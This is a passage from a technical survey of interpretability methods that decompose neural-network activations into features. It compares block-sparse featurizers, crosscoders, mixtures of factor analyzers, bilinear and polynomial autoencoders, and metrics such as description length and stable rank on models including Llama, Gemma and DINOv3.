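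Other methods keep the blocks the same size but let each one use fewer directions, so a shape does not have to move to another block to change size. Dalili and Mahdavi apply a penalty to language models that weakens unneeded directions within a block. Tao and colleagues give every block four ordered directions, and the selection rule can use one, two or four of them on each token, with a separately calibrated score for each option. In their driving models, this explained 66.0% of the variance on average, compared with 67.0% when every active block used all four directions.

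### Blocks shared by two models

Merging takes a different form when one featurizer describes two models at once. Such a featurizer, called a *crosscoder*, assigns one code to a pair of activations and decodes it separately for each model. Researchers use crosscoders to find which features two models share and which belong to only one of them. Jerpelea and Ananthram built a block version for models $A$ and $B$:

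$$z = \Pi_k\bigl(W^A x^A + W^B x^B\bigr), \qquad \hat x^A = \sum_g D_g^A z_g, \qquad \hat x^B = \sum_g D_g^B z_g .$$

A test of the block crosscoder used a new zoo with 64 shapes common to both models and 32 private to each. The crosscoder often put a private shape from model $A$ and an unrelated private shape from model $B$ into the same block. For example, $A$'s decoder could use two of a block's coordinates for a circle, while $B$'s decoder used the third for a line. The block would then look like a shared feature, even though the two shapes could vary independently. An ordinary crosscoder has only one number per feature, so two private features could share that number only if they were always active together and equally strong.

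The remedy assigned blocks in advance to three pools: one for shared features and one for each model's private features. Blocks in $A$'s private pool cannot help reconstruct $B$, and vice versa. This made collisions much rarer in the synthetic data.

The team then trained this version on layer 10 of two vision models, DINOv3 and CLIP, with 4,096 shared blocks and 2,048 private blocks for each model. It explained 71% of the variance in DINOv3 and 66% in CLIP, with only one dead block. It recovered 82% of the blocks found by training a BSF on DINOv3 alone, but only 53% of those found by training one on CLIP alone. CLIP's visual features may be largely a subset of DINOv3's, or they may be harder to recover.

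The pools do not reliably show which features are private to one model. Of the recovered DINOv3 blocks, 73% matched blocks in DINOv3's private pool. But pairing blocks from the two separately trained BSFs revealed few truly private ones. Training may therefore place a feature in a private pool even if the other model has a similar one.

### Guidance from labelled objects

Real activations also show signs of splitting. Jerpelea and Ananthram had to remove quite a few blocks at once from DINOv3 and CLIP to see an effect on a chosen set of features. In *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models*, redirecting a robot's reach to another object took one block in a late layer. In an earlier layer, it took about 20 blocks or 36 SAE features. These counts do not prove that single concepts had split, because an object's colour, shape and position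 may be separate concepts.

Chang and Krutsylo's *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* uses outlines of objects in training images to gather more of the information about each object into one group, their term for a block. They keep the Vanilla architecture and use the outlines in two ways. Before training, for each object category, they take the image patches it mostly covers and set one group's directions to the strongest directions in those patches' activations. After a period of ordinary training, they pick the groups that best represent each category and add two losses for those groups.

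The *contrast loss* concerns what the group reconstructs. For an object $o$, let $\delta x_o$ be the average activation on the object minus the average on patches of the same image without that category. Let $\delta r_o$ be the same difference calculated from the chosen group's contribution alone. The loss is

$$\frac{\|\delta x_o - \delta r_o\|^2}{\|\delta x_o\|^2},$$

which is 0 if the group reconstructs the whole difference and 1 if it contributes nothing. The *detection loss* trains the length of the group's code to separate patches on the object from patches elsewhere. A controller adjusts the weights of the two losses during training. The finished featurizer needs no outlines to process new images.

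Chang and Krutsylo tested which parts matter by training dictionaries of 4,096 groups with 12 directions each on DINOv3, using 75 object categories. In the table, *object contrast* is the share of the difference that one group reconstructs. *Localization* is the average precision of ranking patches on the object above others by the length of a group's code. All values are percentages.

| Training | Object contrast | Localization | Variance explained |
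|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla BSF | 21.4 | 51.7 | 80.4 |
| With initial directions from outlines | 23.6 | 68.6 | 79.6 |
| With both object losses at fixed weights | 42.3 | 74.6 | 77.3 |
| Full method with adjusted weights | 42.8 | 74.8 | 76.9 |

The initial directions mainly improve localization, and the losses account for most of the gain in object contrast. The controller adds little. The full method organizes groups better than the Vanilla BSF, but its reconstruction is somewhat worse, with 3.4 percentage points less variance explained.

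The gain from guidance comes largely from moving information into the leading group. In dictionaries of 1,024 groups, guidance raised the object contrast from 23.3% to 42.5% with one group, and from 44.9% to 52.1% with four. The leading group still does not hold everything about an object, since the contrast with guidance is higher with four groups than with one.

Some of the benefit of guidance extends to categories that had no labels during training. Chang and Krutsylo trained small dictionaries of 75 groups with guidance for about half of the categories, then used separate labelled images to choose a group for each remaining category. At a false-positive rate of about 5%, the chosen groups detected 66% of the image crops containing the object, compared with 57% for the Vanilla BSF and 91% with guidance for every category. With full guidance, AI reviewers judged that 93% of pairs of strongly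 activating images shared a specific meaning, compared with 80% with partial guidance and 60% with none.

When Chang and Krutsylo guided training on the Manifold Zoo by supplying the true contribution of every shape, each of the 128 shapes reached a variance explained above 0.90 in a single group. One dictionary can therefore hold all the shapes whole at the same time, so splits in the zoo come from how training proceeds rather than from a lack of capacity. Because the true contributions were supplied, the result does not test whether a dictionary can discover the shapes on its own.

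The main drawback is the need for labels. The experiments used outlines for 75 kinds of object in 2,000 training images, and these outlines mark objects, not concepts such as lighting or texture. In text, each token that expresses a concept would need a label. Such labels are easy to produce for weekdays or years, but much harder for a manifold that nobody has thought to look for, such as the one for scientific uncertainty that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B.

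## Mixtures of regions, experts and polynomial features

Block-sparse featurizers assume that each concept lies in a flat subspace and that the concepts' contributions add up. Several designs relax one of these assumptions. Some divide activation space into regions and describe each activation by its region and its position within that region. Others still sum contributions but include products of coordinates or of features, which can describe curves directly.

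### The geometry built into an encoder

Hindupur and colleagues, who showed that an encoder fixes the shape of the region in which an atom can be active, also built an alternative called SpaDE. An ordinary encoder scores an atom by a dot product, so the score keeps rising as an activation moves further along the atom's direction. SpaDE instead scores atom $i$ by the activation's squared distance from a learned point $p_i$:

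$$z = \mathrm{sparsemax}\bigl(-\lambda\|x-p_1\|^2,\; \dots,\; -\lambda\|x-p_c\|^2\bigr).$$

Sparsemax returns the list of nonnegative numbers adding up to 1 that is closest to its input, and it usually sets most of them to zero. Suppose the only two points are at 0 and 1 on a line, and $\lambda = 1$. An activation at 0.25 then has the code $(0.75, 0.25)$. If the atoms are at the same two points, the decoder returns 0.25, so the code interpolates between neighbours.

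An atom of this kind is active only near its own point. It can pick out a compact cluster surrounded by other clusters, which no single flat boundary can do, and the number of active atoms can differ between concepts. But every reconstruction is a weighted average of atoms, so raising one coefficient lowers the others. This suits an activation that lies between two neighbouring values of one concept, but not one that contains two unrelated concepts at full strength.

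### Gaussian regions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, apply an older statistical model, the Mixture of Factor Analyzers (MFA), to language models. It describes activation space as $K$ overlapping regions. To generate an activation, the model picks region $k$ with probability $\pi_k$ and then computes

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z_k + \varepsilon .$$

The vector $\mu_k$ is the region's centre, and the columns of $W_k$ are a few local directions. The coordinates $z_k$ follow a standard Gaussian distribution, and the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent across the $d$ dimensions, with variances in a diagonal matrix $\Psi$. Each region is therefore a Gaussian cloud, elongated along its local directions, with covariance $C_k = W_k W_k^\top + \Psi$. As in a block, the axes inside a region are arbitrary and only the subspace they span has meaning.

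To decompose an activation, MFA first computes each region's *responsibility*, the probability that this region produced the activation:

$$r_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal N(x;\mu_k,C_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,\mathcal N(x;\mu_j,C_j)} .$$

It then finds the most probable coordinates within each region, and averages the regions' reconstructions:

$$\hat z_k = (I + W_k^\top\Psi^{-1}W_k)^{-1}W_k^\top\Psi^{-1}(x-\mu_k), \qquad \hat x = \sum_k r_k(x)\,(\mu_k + W_k\hat z_k).$$

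The formula for $\hat z_k$ is a least-squares fit shrunk towards the centre. For one local direction of length $w$ and noise variance $\psi$, it keeps a fraction $w^2/(w^2+\psi)$ of the activation's offset along that direction.

The regions can follow a curve by covering it with short flat pieces. On a circle of radius 1, suppose each of $N$ regions covers an equal arc with a single local direction. The best straight segment for an arc leaves a worst error of

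$$\tfrac12\bigl(1-\cos(\pi/N)\bigr).$$

Five regions bring the error below 0.1, while an SAE with one active atom needs 32 atoms. Doubling the number of regions cuts the error to about a quarter, while doubling the number of atoms cuts it to about half. A single region centred on the origin with two local directions could also cover the whole plane, as a block does, but this one large Gaussian would put much of its probability in the empty middle of the circle. Because training maximizes the probability of the data, splitting the circle between regions fits better when the noise is small. MFA training can therefore favour tiling a manifold even when a single region could cover it.

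### Regions in Llama and Gemma

Shafran and colleagues trained 12 of these models, on two layers each of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, with about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions and ten local directions per region. They placed the initial centres by clustering 4 million activations and then trained on 100 million. The largest model for Llama stores about 1.4 billion numbers, roughly five times as many as an SAE with 32,768 atoms.

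Some regions were narrow, containing a single word in different contexts, and others covered broad topics such as film genres. In a narrow region for the word "National", the centre promoted continuations such as "Association" and "Museum". One local direction promoted sports words such as "League" and "Hockey", and another promoted "Committee" and "Congress". As the number of regions grew, Gemma's became mostly narrow, while Llama's stayed mostly broad even at 32,000.

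Concepts often spanned several regions. For example, happiness and surprise had separate regions within a neighbourhood that covered emotions in general. The team took 670 regions from the 8,000-region models and used a language model to judge whether each one shared a theme with its three nearest neighbours. Of these regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one neighbour and 20% with all three. One can therefore search for larger concepts by moving between neighbouring centres. But the regions still have to be regrouped, because a region may contain only part of a concept, and a shared theme does not show that the regions join into a curve.

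Within one region, MFA's decomposition has two main parts, the centre and the local offset, while an SAE's may have dozens of active atoms. The team decomposed 50 activations with each method and judged whether each part made sense in its context. Weighting the parts by length, they found 96% of MFA's decomposition interpretable, compared with 29% for the SAEs.

The weighting makes this gap hard to interpret. All activations in a layer can share a large average vector, which MFA includes in every centre. If a centre is nine times as long as the offset, an understandable centre gives a score of 90% even when the offset is not understandable. The two methods were also tested differently. An SAE atom passed if its existing description related to the context, while an MFA offset passed if nearby activations in the region shared a concept that distant ones lacked.

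### Localization and steering results

A stronger test is whether a method's parts isolate information that the model uses. Shafran and colleagues used a benchmark that replaces part of an activation with the corresponding part from another prompt and checks whether the answer changes as predicted. Three of its four tasks concern a city's continent, language or country, and the fourth concerns the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question.

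Desiderata-Based Masking (DBM) used labelled examples to select the relevant parts of MFA and the SAEs. The table also gives scores for principal components (PCA), DBM as a supervised baseline, and Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which uses labels to learn the subspace itself. All values are accuracies in percent.

| Model | Task | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
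| Gemma 2 2B | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Multiple choice | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Multiple choice | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

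MFA beat the SAEs on all eight tasks, by 4 to 15 percentage points. It also did slightly better than DAS on continents, but DAS was far ahead on multiple choice. Part of the lead over SAEs may come from the training data. The team trained these MFAs on the benchmark's own training examples but took the SAE scores from the benchmark's publication, which used large general-purpose SAEs. An SAE trained on the same examples would be a fairer baseline.

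The local directions contributed little to the results on cities. In Gemma, when the selection procedure could use only the centres, the scores for continent, language and country were 86%, 64% and 59%, almost the same as before, so a list of cluster centres is enough for these attributes. On multiple choice, accuracy fell from 80% to 39% without the local directions, so the geometry inside a region matters for that task.

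For steering, the team moved the activation towards a centre instead of adding a direction to it:

$$x \mapsto (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\mu_k .$$

The steering experiments used 15 strengths for each of 250 centres or SAE atoms per setting, and a language model rated the resulting text for fluency and for how well it matched the intended concept. MFA's median score was roughly double the SAEs' on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, except at layer 8. Prompting and a supervised steering method did better than both MFA and the SAEs. Adding more regions did not consistently improve the results.

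Moving towards a centre ends at a typical location in activation space, while adding a large multiple of an atom can push the activation far outside the usual range. This advantage does not depend on MFA. The team added directions for the SAEs because earlier work had found this most effective for them. Steering towards centres found by ordinary clustering would show how much the Gaussian model contributes. The benchmark used only the centres, so it provides no evidence about moving along a curve inside a region or from one region to the next.

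### Choosing one region or adding several

According to Fel and colleagues, a more basic fault of MFA is that it assumes each activation comes from one region, while the additive mixture of manifolds assumes a sum of several concepts. In MFA, responsibilities of 0.5 for each of two regions mean that the two are equally likely to have produced the activation, not that both are present.

Suppose an activation is $x = a + b$, where $a$ and $b$ have length 1 and lie in perpendicular subspaces, and each subspace has its own region centred on the origin. If we ignore the shrinkage, the first region reconstructs $a$ and the second reconstructs $b$. If all the responsibility goes to one region, the result explains half of the squared length of $x$. Equal responsibilities give $(a+b)/2$, which explains three quarters. Adding the two reconstructions without weighting them would recover $x$ exactly.

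Fel and colleagues put this geometrically, saying that no weighted average of points from the individual subspaces can reach the space they jointly span. That holds for bounded shapes, such as two circles of fixed radius, but not for subspaces, since the average of $2a$ and $2b$ is $a+b$. MFA fails to reach $a+b$ because it computes each region's coordinates as though that region alone had produced the activation, which gives $a$ and $b$ rather than $2a$ and $2b$.

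On their synthetic data, in which each activation is a sum of points from four shapes, MFA recovered individual contributions with an average variance explained of only 0.38, and its reconstruction of whole activations levelled off near 0.47. The team then kept the local subspaces MFA had learned but replaced its decoder. For each activation, the new decoder selects the $k$ best-fitting subspaces and solves for all their coordinates together by least squares, in some cases after brief further training. This raised recovery to 0.88, not far below the 0.93 to 0.97 of their block-sparse featurizers.

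The repair suggests that MFA had found useful subspaces but combined them badly, although any further training may have improved the subspaces too. Fel and colleagues call the additive decoder a heuristic because it drops the assumption that justified the training, that each activation belongs to one region. It is also unclear how the decoder should handle the regions' centres in a language model. The synthetic shapes all have an average of zero, so nothing is lost by using local subspaces alone. In Gemma, the centres carried everything MFA needed for the facts about cities, so leaving them out would lose that information, but adding up the centres of several regions would count the shared average vector several times.

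Because the data were built as sums, the test shows how MFA performs if activations are sums, but not whether they are. The argument that sums need fewer parts applies to any model, however. To represent every combination of seven weekdays and a hundred years, a mixture with one region per combination needs 700 regions, while a sum needs 107 parts. Local directions reduce the number of regions, since a region for Tuesday could represent the years along its own directions, but the mixture would then have to learn the years again for Wednesday.

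Because the regions are narrow, both descriptions could be partly right. A word such as "National" selects a region, and the context moves the activation within it. Some contextual features, such as formality, presumably apply to many words, and MFA would need a separate copy of them in each region. Comparing the local subspaces of different regions would test this. If the same directions recur in thousands of regions, a shared dictionary would describe the context more compactly, but the mixture is the better model if most directions are specific to their region.

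Dalili and Mahdavi's clusters in GPT-2 gave some evidence for regional structure. On the vision model DINOv3, Fel and colleagues found that keeping only the MFA region with the highest responsibility barely reduced the variance explained. So on real activations, too, the mixture mostly uses one region for each activation, and averaging over several adds little.

### Small experts that add up

SMixAE, which Francel proposed in 2026 for finding manifolds in language models without labels, also divides the work among many small units, called experts. Unlike MFA, it adds the outputs of several experts. As Fel and colleagues describe it, the encoder applies a linear map and the function LeakyReLU, which keeps positive numbers and shrinks negative ones. It splits the result into one part $h_e$ for each expert, and a further matrix $P_e$ compresses each part to $b$ numbers:

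$$(h_1,\dots,h_K) = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}(Wx + c), \qquad u_e = P_e h_e .$$

The vector $u_e$ is the expert's *bottleneck*. SMixAE selects the experts with the longest bottleneck vectors across a whole batch, as BatchTopK does with atoms. Each expert's own matrix then expands its bottleneck, and a shared matrix converts the results into a reconstruction of the activation.

Decoding uses only matrix multiplications, so each expert's contribution stays in a flat subspace of at most $b$ dimensions. The nonlinear step affects which coordinates an expert assigns to an activation, but not the shapes it can produce. An expert is therefore similar to a block, and a circle would again appear only in a plot of its coordinates.

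SMixAE recovered the synthetic shapes with an average score of 0.71, much better than MFA. Fel and colleagues note that its poor performance on such data was already known. They raised SMixAE's score to 0.85 by removing the LeakyReLU and selecting experts separately for each activation.

They removed the LeakyReLU because nonnegative codes confine a block to a cone. This reason applies less clearly here than to a plain ReLU placed directly on the code, because the bottleneck matrix comes after the LeakyReLU and can have negative entries. If two hidden units receive $t$ and $-t$, subtracting the second output from the first gives a fixed multiple of $t$, whatever its sign. The original encoder could therefore have learned signed coordinates, using two hidden units for each. Either training did not reach this solution, or most of the improvement came from the new selection rule.

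After both changes, SMixAE is nearly the same as the Vanilla BSF, because its two encoder matrices amount to one linear map, and so do its two decoder matrices. The remaining difference in scores must come from details such as the settings or how factored matrices affect training.

### Curves from products of coordinates

The bilinear autoencoders of Dooms and Gauderis, in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, move away from flat geometry at the encoder. Each feature is a product of two linear readings of the activation,

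$$z_i = (l_i\cdot x)(r_i\cdot x),$$

and the autoencoder reconstructs the products of the activation's coordinates, $x_a x_b$, instead of the coordinates themselves. An activation with 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million distinct products. Training does not need to list them, because the dot product between two such lists of products is the square of the dot product between the original activations.

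A circle shows what products make possible. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be an activation's coordinates in the plane of a circle with radius 1. The features $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ each vary around the circle, but their sum does not:

$$x_1^2 + x_2^2 = 1 .$$

A linear function of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is constant only along straight lines, unless it is constant everywhere. Setting a combination of quadratic features equal to a constant, however, can give the equation of a circle, an ellipse or a hyperbola. This equation describes the curve itself, whereas a block describes only the plane that contains it. The equation does not restrict coordinates outside the plane, so it can still hold when other concepts are active in perpendicular directions.

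Pairwise products of coordinates lose the sign of an activation, since $x$ and $-x$ have the same products. At angle $\theta$ on the unit circle, $x_1^2 - x_2^2 = \cos 2\theta$ and $2x_1x_2 = \sin 2\theta$, so the quadratic features determine the position only up to a half-turn. If the months were evenly spaced on a circle centred on the origin, January and July would look identical. Seven weekdays on such a circle would remain distinct, because no two of them lie opposite each other. Adding a coordinate that always equals 1 would remove the ambiguity, because its products with the other coordinates are the original coordinates. A large constant component in the activations could have the same effect.

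Sums of concepts are harder to handle. If $x = a + b$, the matrix of products is

$$xx^\top = aa^\top + ab^\top + ba^\top + bb^\top ,$$

so two active concepts create cross terms that belong to neither alone. Four active concepts have four terms of their own and six pairs of cross terms. A code that was sparse in the original activation can become much less sparse after the squaring, and the autoencoder may spend features on pairs of concepts that merely occur together.

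The method lets researchers study a quadratic feature through its weights, without first collecting texts that activate it. The evidence that such features correspond to concept manifolds is still weak, because hand-picked plots cannot show how many features have a curved shape or whether the model uses those shapes.

### Interactions between features in the decoder

*PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) also uses products, but it multiplies sparse features instead of raw coordinates, in order to represent how concepts combine. An ordinary SAE can represent "Starbucks" with a dedicated atom, which hides its parts, or as the sum of atoms for "star" and "coffee", which is also how it would represent a text that mentions both separately. PolySAE lets the two atoms together produce a direction that neither produces alone.

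The encoder is an ordinary linear one with ReLU and a rule such as TopK. The decoder first compresses the code $z$ to a shorter list $s = U^\top z$, where the columns of $U$ are perpendicular and of length 1. It then computes

$$\hat x = a + C_1 s + \lambda_2\, C_2\, s_{1:R_2}^{\,2} + \lambda_3\, C_3\, s_{1:R_3}^{\,3} .$$

The powers apply to each entry separately, and the higher-order terms use only the first $R_2$ or $R_3$ entries. Squaring a sum creates products, so if atoms $i$ and $j$ are both active, the second term contains $z_i z_j$ multiplied by a direction specific to that pair. Setting $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ to zero gives an ordinary SAE.

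A separate direction for every pair of atoms would require far too many parameters. PolySAE builds all of these directions from a small shared set, and 64 entries in the higher terms were enough to capture most of the interactions. On GPT-2 small, this adds about 3% to the parameter count.

The team trained PolySAE versions of TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Gemma 2 2B. Simple classifiers trained on the codes had F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) about 8% higher on average than with ordinary SAEs, and reconstruction error was comparable. The distributions of feature values for different classes were also 2 to 10 times further apart.

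Koromilas and colleagues also checked whether the interactions merely reflect which features occur together. The strength of an interaction had a correlation of 0.06 with how often its features occurred together, compared with 0.82 for the covariance between ordinary SAE features, which is expected to be high because covariance partly measures co-occurrence. The low correlation rules out co-occurrence as a simple explanation for the interactions, but meaningless interaction weights would also have a correlation near zero. Steering provides more direct evidence that the interactions are meaningful, since adding the learned interaction directions moved the model's output towards the combined meaning.

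Although the motivation is composition, the formula also gives each atom a curved path. If atom $i$ is the only active one and its coefficient is $t$, its contribution has the form

$$t\,a_i + t^2 b_i + t^3 c_i ,$$

where the three vectors depend on the learned matrices. As $t$ grows from zero, this traces a curve that can span three dimensions. Two active atoms trace a curved surface. PolySAE is therefore a featurizer with a learned curved decoder, and it works on language models in the sense that it reconstructs their activations and supports classifiers.

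Its curves fit the weekday circle poorly, though. Doubling $t$ moves the point both along the curve and away from the origin, so one coefficient would have to encode both which day is present and how strongly. The path also starts at the origin and, for large $t$, continues outward in a fixed direction, whereas a circle closes on itself. An open curve, such as the one for years, would be easier to fit. The main results concern classification, interactions and steering, so they leave open whether any atom's path follows the curve of a known concept.

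Interactions also make individual atoms harder to interpret. An atom in an ordinary SAE contributes the same direction every time it is active, but in PolySAE its effect depends on which other atoms are active. Because all pairs share a few interaction directions, even unrelated atoms can affect each other. Raising one atom's coefficient to steer the model also changes the contributions of the atoms it interacts with.

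### A curved chart for each concept

A more direct approach would give every concept its own *chart*, a learned function from a few coordinates to a curved shape. The additive mixture of manifolds would then become

$$\hat x = \sum_{i \in S} g_i(u_i),$$

where $S$ is the set of active concepts and $g_i$ turns the coordinates $u_i$ into a point on manifold $i$. For a circle in the plane of two directions $D_1$ and $D_2$, the function could be $g(\theta) = D_1\cos\theta + D_2\sin\theta$. Its single coordinate is the day's position, and it cannot produce points in the empty middle, as a block can.

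No one appears to have shown yet that such a featurizer recovers known concept manifolds in a language model. A flexible function can draw a curve through unrelated concepts, so good reconstruction would be weak evidence that it had found a real manifold. Closed loops are also difficult, because a single coordinate cannot cover one without a jump. Mathematicians solve this with an *atlas*, a set of overlapping charts. *Variational Atlas Autoencoders and Self-Supervised Chart Selection* (2026) takes this approach and tests it on standard academic datasets. An atlas uses one chart for each point, so separating several concepts within one activation would require an extra step.

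*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) combines an SAE with a variational autoencoder, a network that encodes each input as a probability distribution. The paper proves that the hybrid's best solutions recover certain kinds of data spread over a union of manifolds. In experiments that included language-model activations, the hybrid produced sparser codes than comparable SAEs without increasing the reconstruction error. But in a union, each data point lies on one manifold, as in MFA. A sparser code for the whole activation also does not show that the months, for example, have their own chart.

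A synthetic benchmark could at least test charts before anyone applies them to real activations, if its data do not already favour a list of separate atoms. *Manifold-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a research plan, proposes to build a synthetic benchmark and develop SAEs that model manifolds explicitly. Its circle consists of 32 fixed directions. One is active at a time, sometimes with its two neighbours at 30% of the strength. An ordinary SAE with one atom per direction would match the true dictionary exactly. For a curved chart to do better, the benchmark would have to draw positions from the whole circle, including those between the 32 points.

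## How the methods are measured and compared

Reconstruction error is easy to measure, but it cannot be used to rank these methods. Fel and colleagues trained 288 featurizers on the vision model DINOv3, with blocks of 1 to 32 directions. Reconstruction improved whenever they added blocks, allowed more blocks to be active or made the blocks larger. A single block with as many directions as the activation has coordinates would reconstruct every activation perfectly without separating it into features.

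A low error also doesn't show that a featurizer has found the right directions. Shi and colleagues review an experiment on synthetic activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs with 3,200 atoms explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the true directions had an atom with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of the directions in the same setting, so it was possible to find them.

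### What to hold equal

Suppose a BSF has 1,000 blocks of three directions, and an SAE has 3,000 atoms. If the BSF can use four blocks and the SAE four atoms, the BSF describes an activation with 12 numbers and the SAE with only 4, which favours the BSF. If each can use 12 numbers, the SAE can combine any 12 atoms, while the BSF must choose four fixed groups of three. An SAE with the same directions and signed coefficients could copy any code the BSF produces, so its best reconstruction would be at least as good.

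Several of Fel and colleagues' vision results compare blocks with single atoms at the same number of active units. With 64 active units, maps of where a concept appears in an image were about five times smoother for blocks of four than for single atoms, but the blocks had four times as many active numbers. To test how well one unit detects an object class, they used labelled images to fit a direction inside each block, whereas an atom has only one direction and needs no fitting. The test therefore measures the information a block offers to someone with labels, which is more than its length alone provides.

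Matching the number of parameters has other side effects. The Grassmannian BSF uses its decoder as its encoder, so for the same number of parameters it can have about twice as many directions as an SAE with a separate encoder. By contrast, an MFA with 32,000 regions and ten local directions in each stores 352,000 vectors, but it can describe an activation in one region with that region's label and ten coordinates.

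Training can differ as well. Even in their matched comparison on GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi normalized the activations and gradually raised the learning rate at the start of training for SASA but not for the ordinary SAEs. These differences could have helped or hurt SASA, and only a run with identical settings would show which.

Their comparison on Mistral 7B is even looser. SASA had a mean first-letter absorption of 25.9% with 80 active coefficients per token, while a published SAE had 66.1% with 285. In the GPT-2 experiments with 24,576 directions, mean first-letter absorption roughly doubled or more for every featurizer when the number of active coefficients rose from 60 to 240, so the difference in sparsity could explain part of the gap.

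### Description length

One way to compare codes of different forms is to count the bits needed to transmit them. Imagine sending activations to someone who must rebuild each one to a chosen accuracy. A good featurizer makes the message short. Fel and colleagues add up four costs per activation:

$$L_\delta = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + \sum_g p_g\sum_{j=1}^{b}\tfrac12\log_2^+\!\frac{\sigma_{gj}^2}{\delta} + \sum_a \tfrac12\log_2^+\!\frac{\rho_a}{\delta} + \frac{G\,b\,(d-b)}{2N}\log_2 N .$$

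The terms are the bits needed to encode which $k$ of the $G$ blocks are active, the coordinates inside them, the reconstruction error, and the dictionary. Here $\delta$ is the squared error allowed in each dimension, and $p_g$ is the share of activations on which block $g$ is active. When block $g$ is active, its coordinates have variances $\sigma_{gj}^2$. The reconstruction error has variances $\rho_a$ along its principal components. The function $\log_2^+$ equals $\log_2$ where that is positive and zero elsewhere.

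The first term gives blocks their main advantage. Choosing 4 of 1,000 blocks takes

$$\log_2\binom{1000}{4} \approx 35 \text{ bits},$$

while choosing 12 of 3,000 atoms takes

$$\log_2\binom{3000}{12} \approx 110 \text{ bits}.$$

Both codes contain 12 numbers, but one block label replaces three atom labels. The 75-bit saving depends on the concepts needing several dimensions. If four concepts need only one dimension each, the SAE can use 4 atoms, whose labels take about 42 bits, and the saving shrinks to 6 bits.

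A coordinate with a variance 16 times $\delta$ takes 2 bits, and one with a variance below $\delta$ takes none, so directions that a block leaves unused add almost nothing to the message length. The third term counts the bits needed to send whatever the code leaves out, which brings every featurizer to the same accuracy and makes the message longer when the reconstruction is poor. Larger blocks reduce the bits in this term but increase the bits spent on coordinates.

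The dictionary is sent once, so its size in bits is divided among the $N$ activations. If $N$ is 250 million and each activation has 768 coordinates, a dictionary of 4,096 blocks of three directions would add about half a bit per activation, and one of 32,768 blocks of four directions would add about 5.6 bits.

The formula treats every set of $k$ blocks as equally likely, so it counts more bits than necessary when some blocks are almost always active or when one unit's activity predicts another's. Atoms that together cover one manifold are predictable in this way, so a better code could identify the active ones in fewer bits. The formula therefore probably makes SAEs look somewhat less compact than they are.

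Description length as Fel and colleagues compute it can favour a featurizer that finds a compact subspace, but it gives no further advantage to one that also captures the curve inside. The second term encodes each block's coordinates as if they came from a Gaussian cloud, so a circle takes as many bits as a filled cloud with the same variance. For a circle of radius 1 and $\delta = 0.01$, the two coordinates take about 5.6 bits, while sending only the angle, with the same total error, would take about 3.4.

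### Choosing the accuracy on DINOv3

The result depends on $\delta$, so Fel and colleagues tested how accurate the activations must be for practical tasks. They trained linear classifiers on DINOv3's activations and froze the classifiers. They then degraded the activations by rounding each coordinate to the nearest multiple of a step size, using larger and larger steps. Image classification and the labelling of image regions were almost unaffected until the variance explained fell to about 0.8. Depth estimation needed about 0.9 to keep 95% of its original accuracy.

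These accuracy floors apply only to damage from rounding, which spreads small errors over all coordinates. A featurizer can instead lose one concept entirely and reproduce the rest well. Variance explained could be 0.8 in both cases, but a task that relies on the missing concept would fail only in the second. Passing each featurizer's own reconstructions to the frozen classifiers would be a more direct test.

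When the methods had to explain at least 0.8 of the variance, the Grassmannian BSF gave shorter descriptions than an SAE at every dictionary size and sparsity level tested. Its descriptions were shortest with blocks of 2 to 4 directions, and the best block size fell as the number of blocks grew. The Vanilla design did best with blocks of 1 to 3, where a block size of 1 is an ordinary SAE. The Group Lasso design tolerated larger blocks but left more error to transmit. Fel and colleagues found similar results at stricter thresholds, up to 0.99. They caution that description length changes little near its minimum and that they tested only a coarse grid of block sizes, so they are more confident that moderate blocks help than that any particular size is best.

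They also measured MFA's description length. It was long at first, because MFA gives many regions a small share of the responsibility for each activation. Keeping only the most probable region shortened it greatly and barely changed the reconstruction. Description length can thus depend heavily on whether negligible coefficients are discarded before counting.

### How many dimensions a block uses

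The best block size describes a whole dictionary, but a single block can be described by its *stable rank*, the total variance of its codes divided by their variance along the direction in which they vary most. A block that uses only one direction has a stable rank of 1, and one that fills a plane evenly has a stable rank of 2. On DINOv3, the average levelled off near 3, even when each block had 16 directions. Fel and colleagues conclude that the model's visual concepts are roughly three-dimensional on average.

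Stable rank is low when one or two directions dominate, even if many others each carry a little variance. In the vision model InceptionV1, for example, the contribution of the block for curve orientation is a sum of waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on as the curve turns through 360°. The first three waves carry 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, and each occupies a plane. If the variance in the largest plane is divided evenly between its two directions, the stable rank is at most about 3.4, but reproducing 89% of the variance takes six dimensions. The smaller waves are real, since noise of the same total strength put only about 0.04% of the variance into each.

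A second measure on DINOv3, the *effective rank*, gives a different result. It is the exponential of the entropy of the variance shares, and it counts weak directions more fully. It was about 10 for Vanilla and Grassmannian blocks of 16 directions, and about 3 for the Group Lasso design. "Three-dimensional" is therefore a fair description of where most of a typical block's strongest variation lies, but not of everything the block contains.

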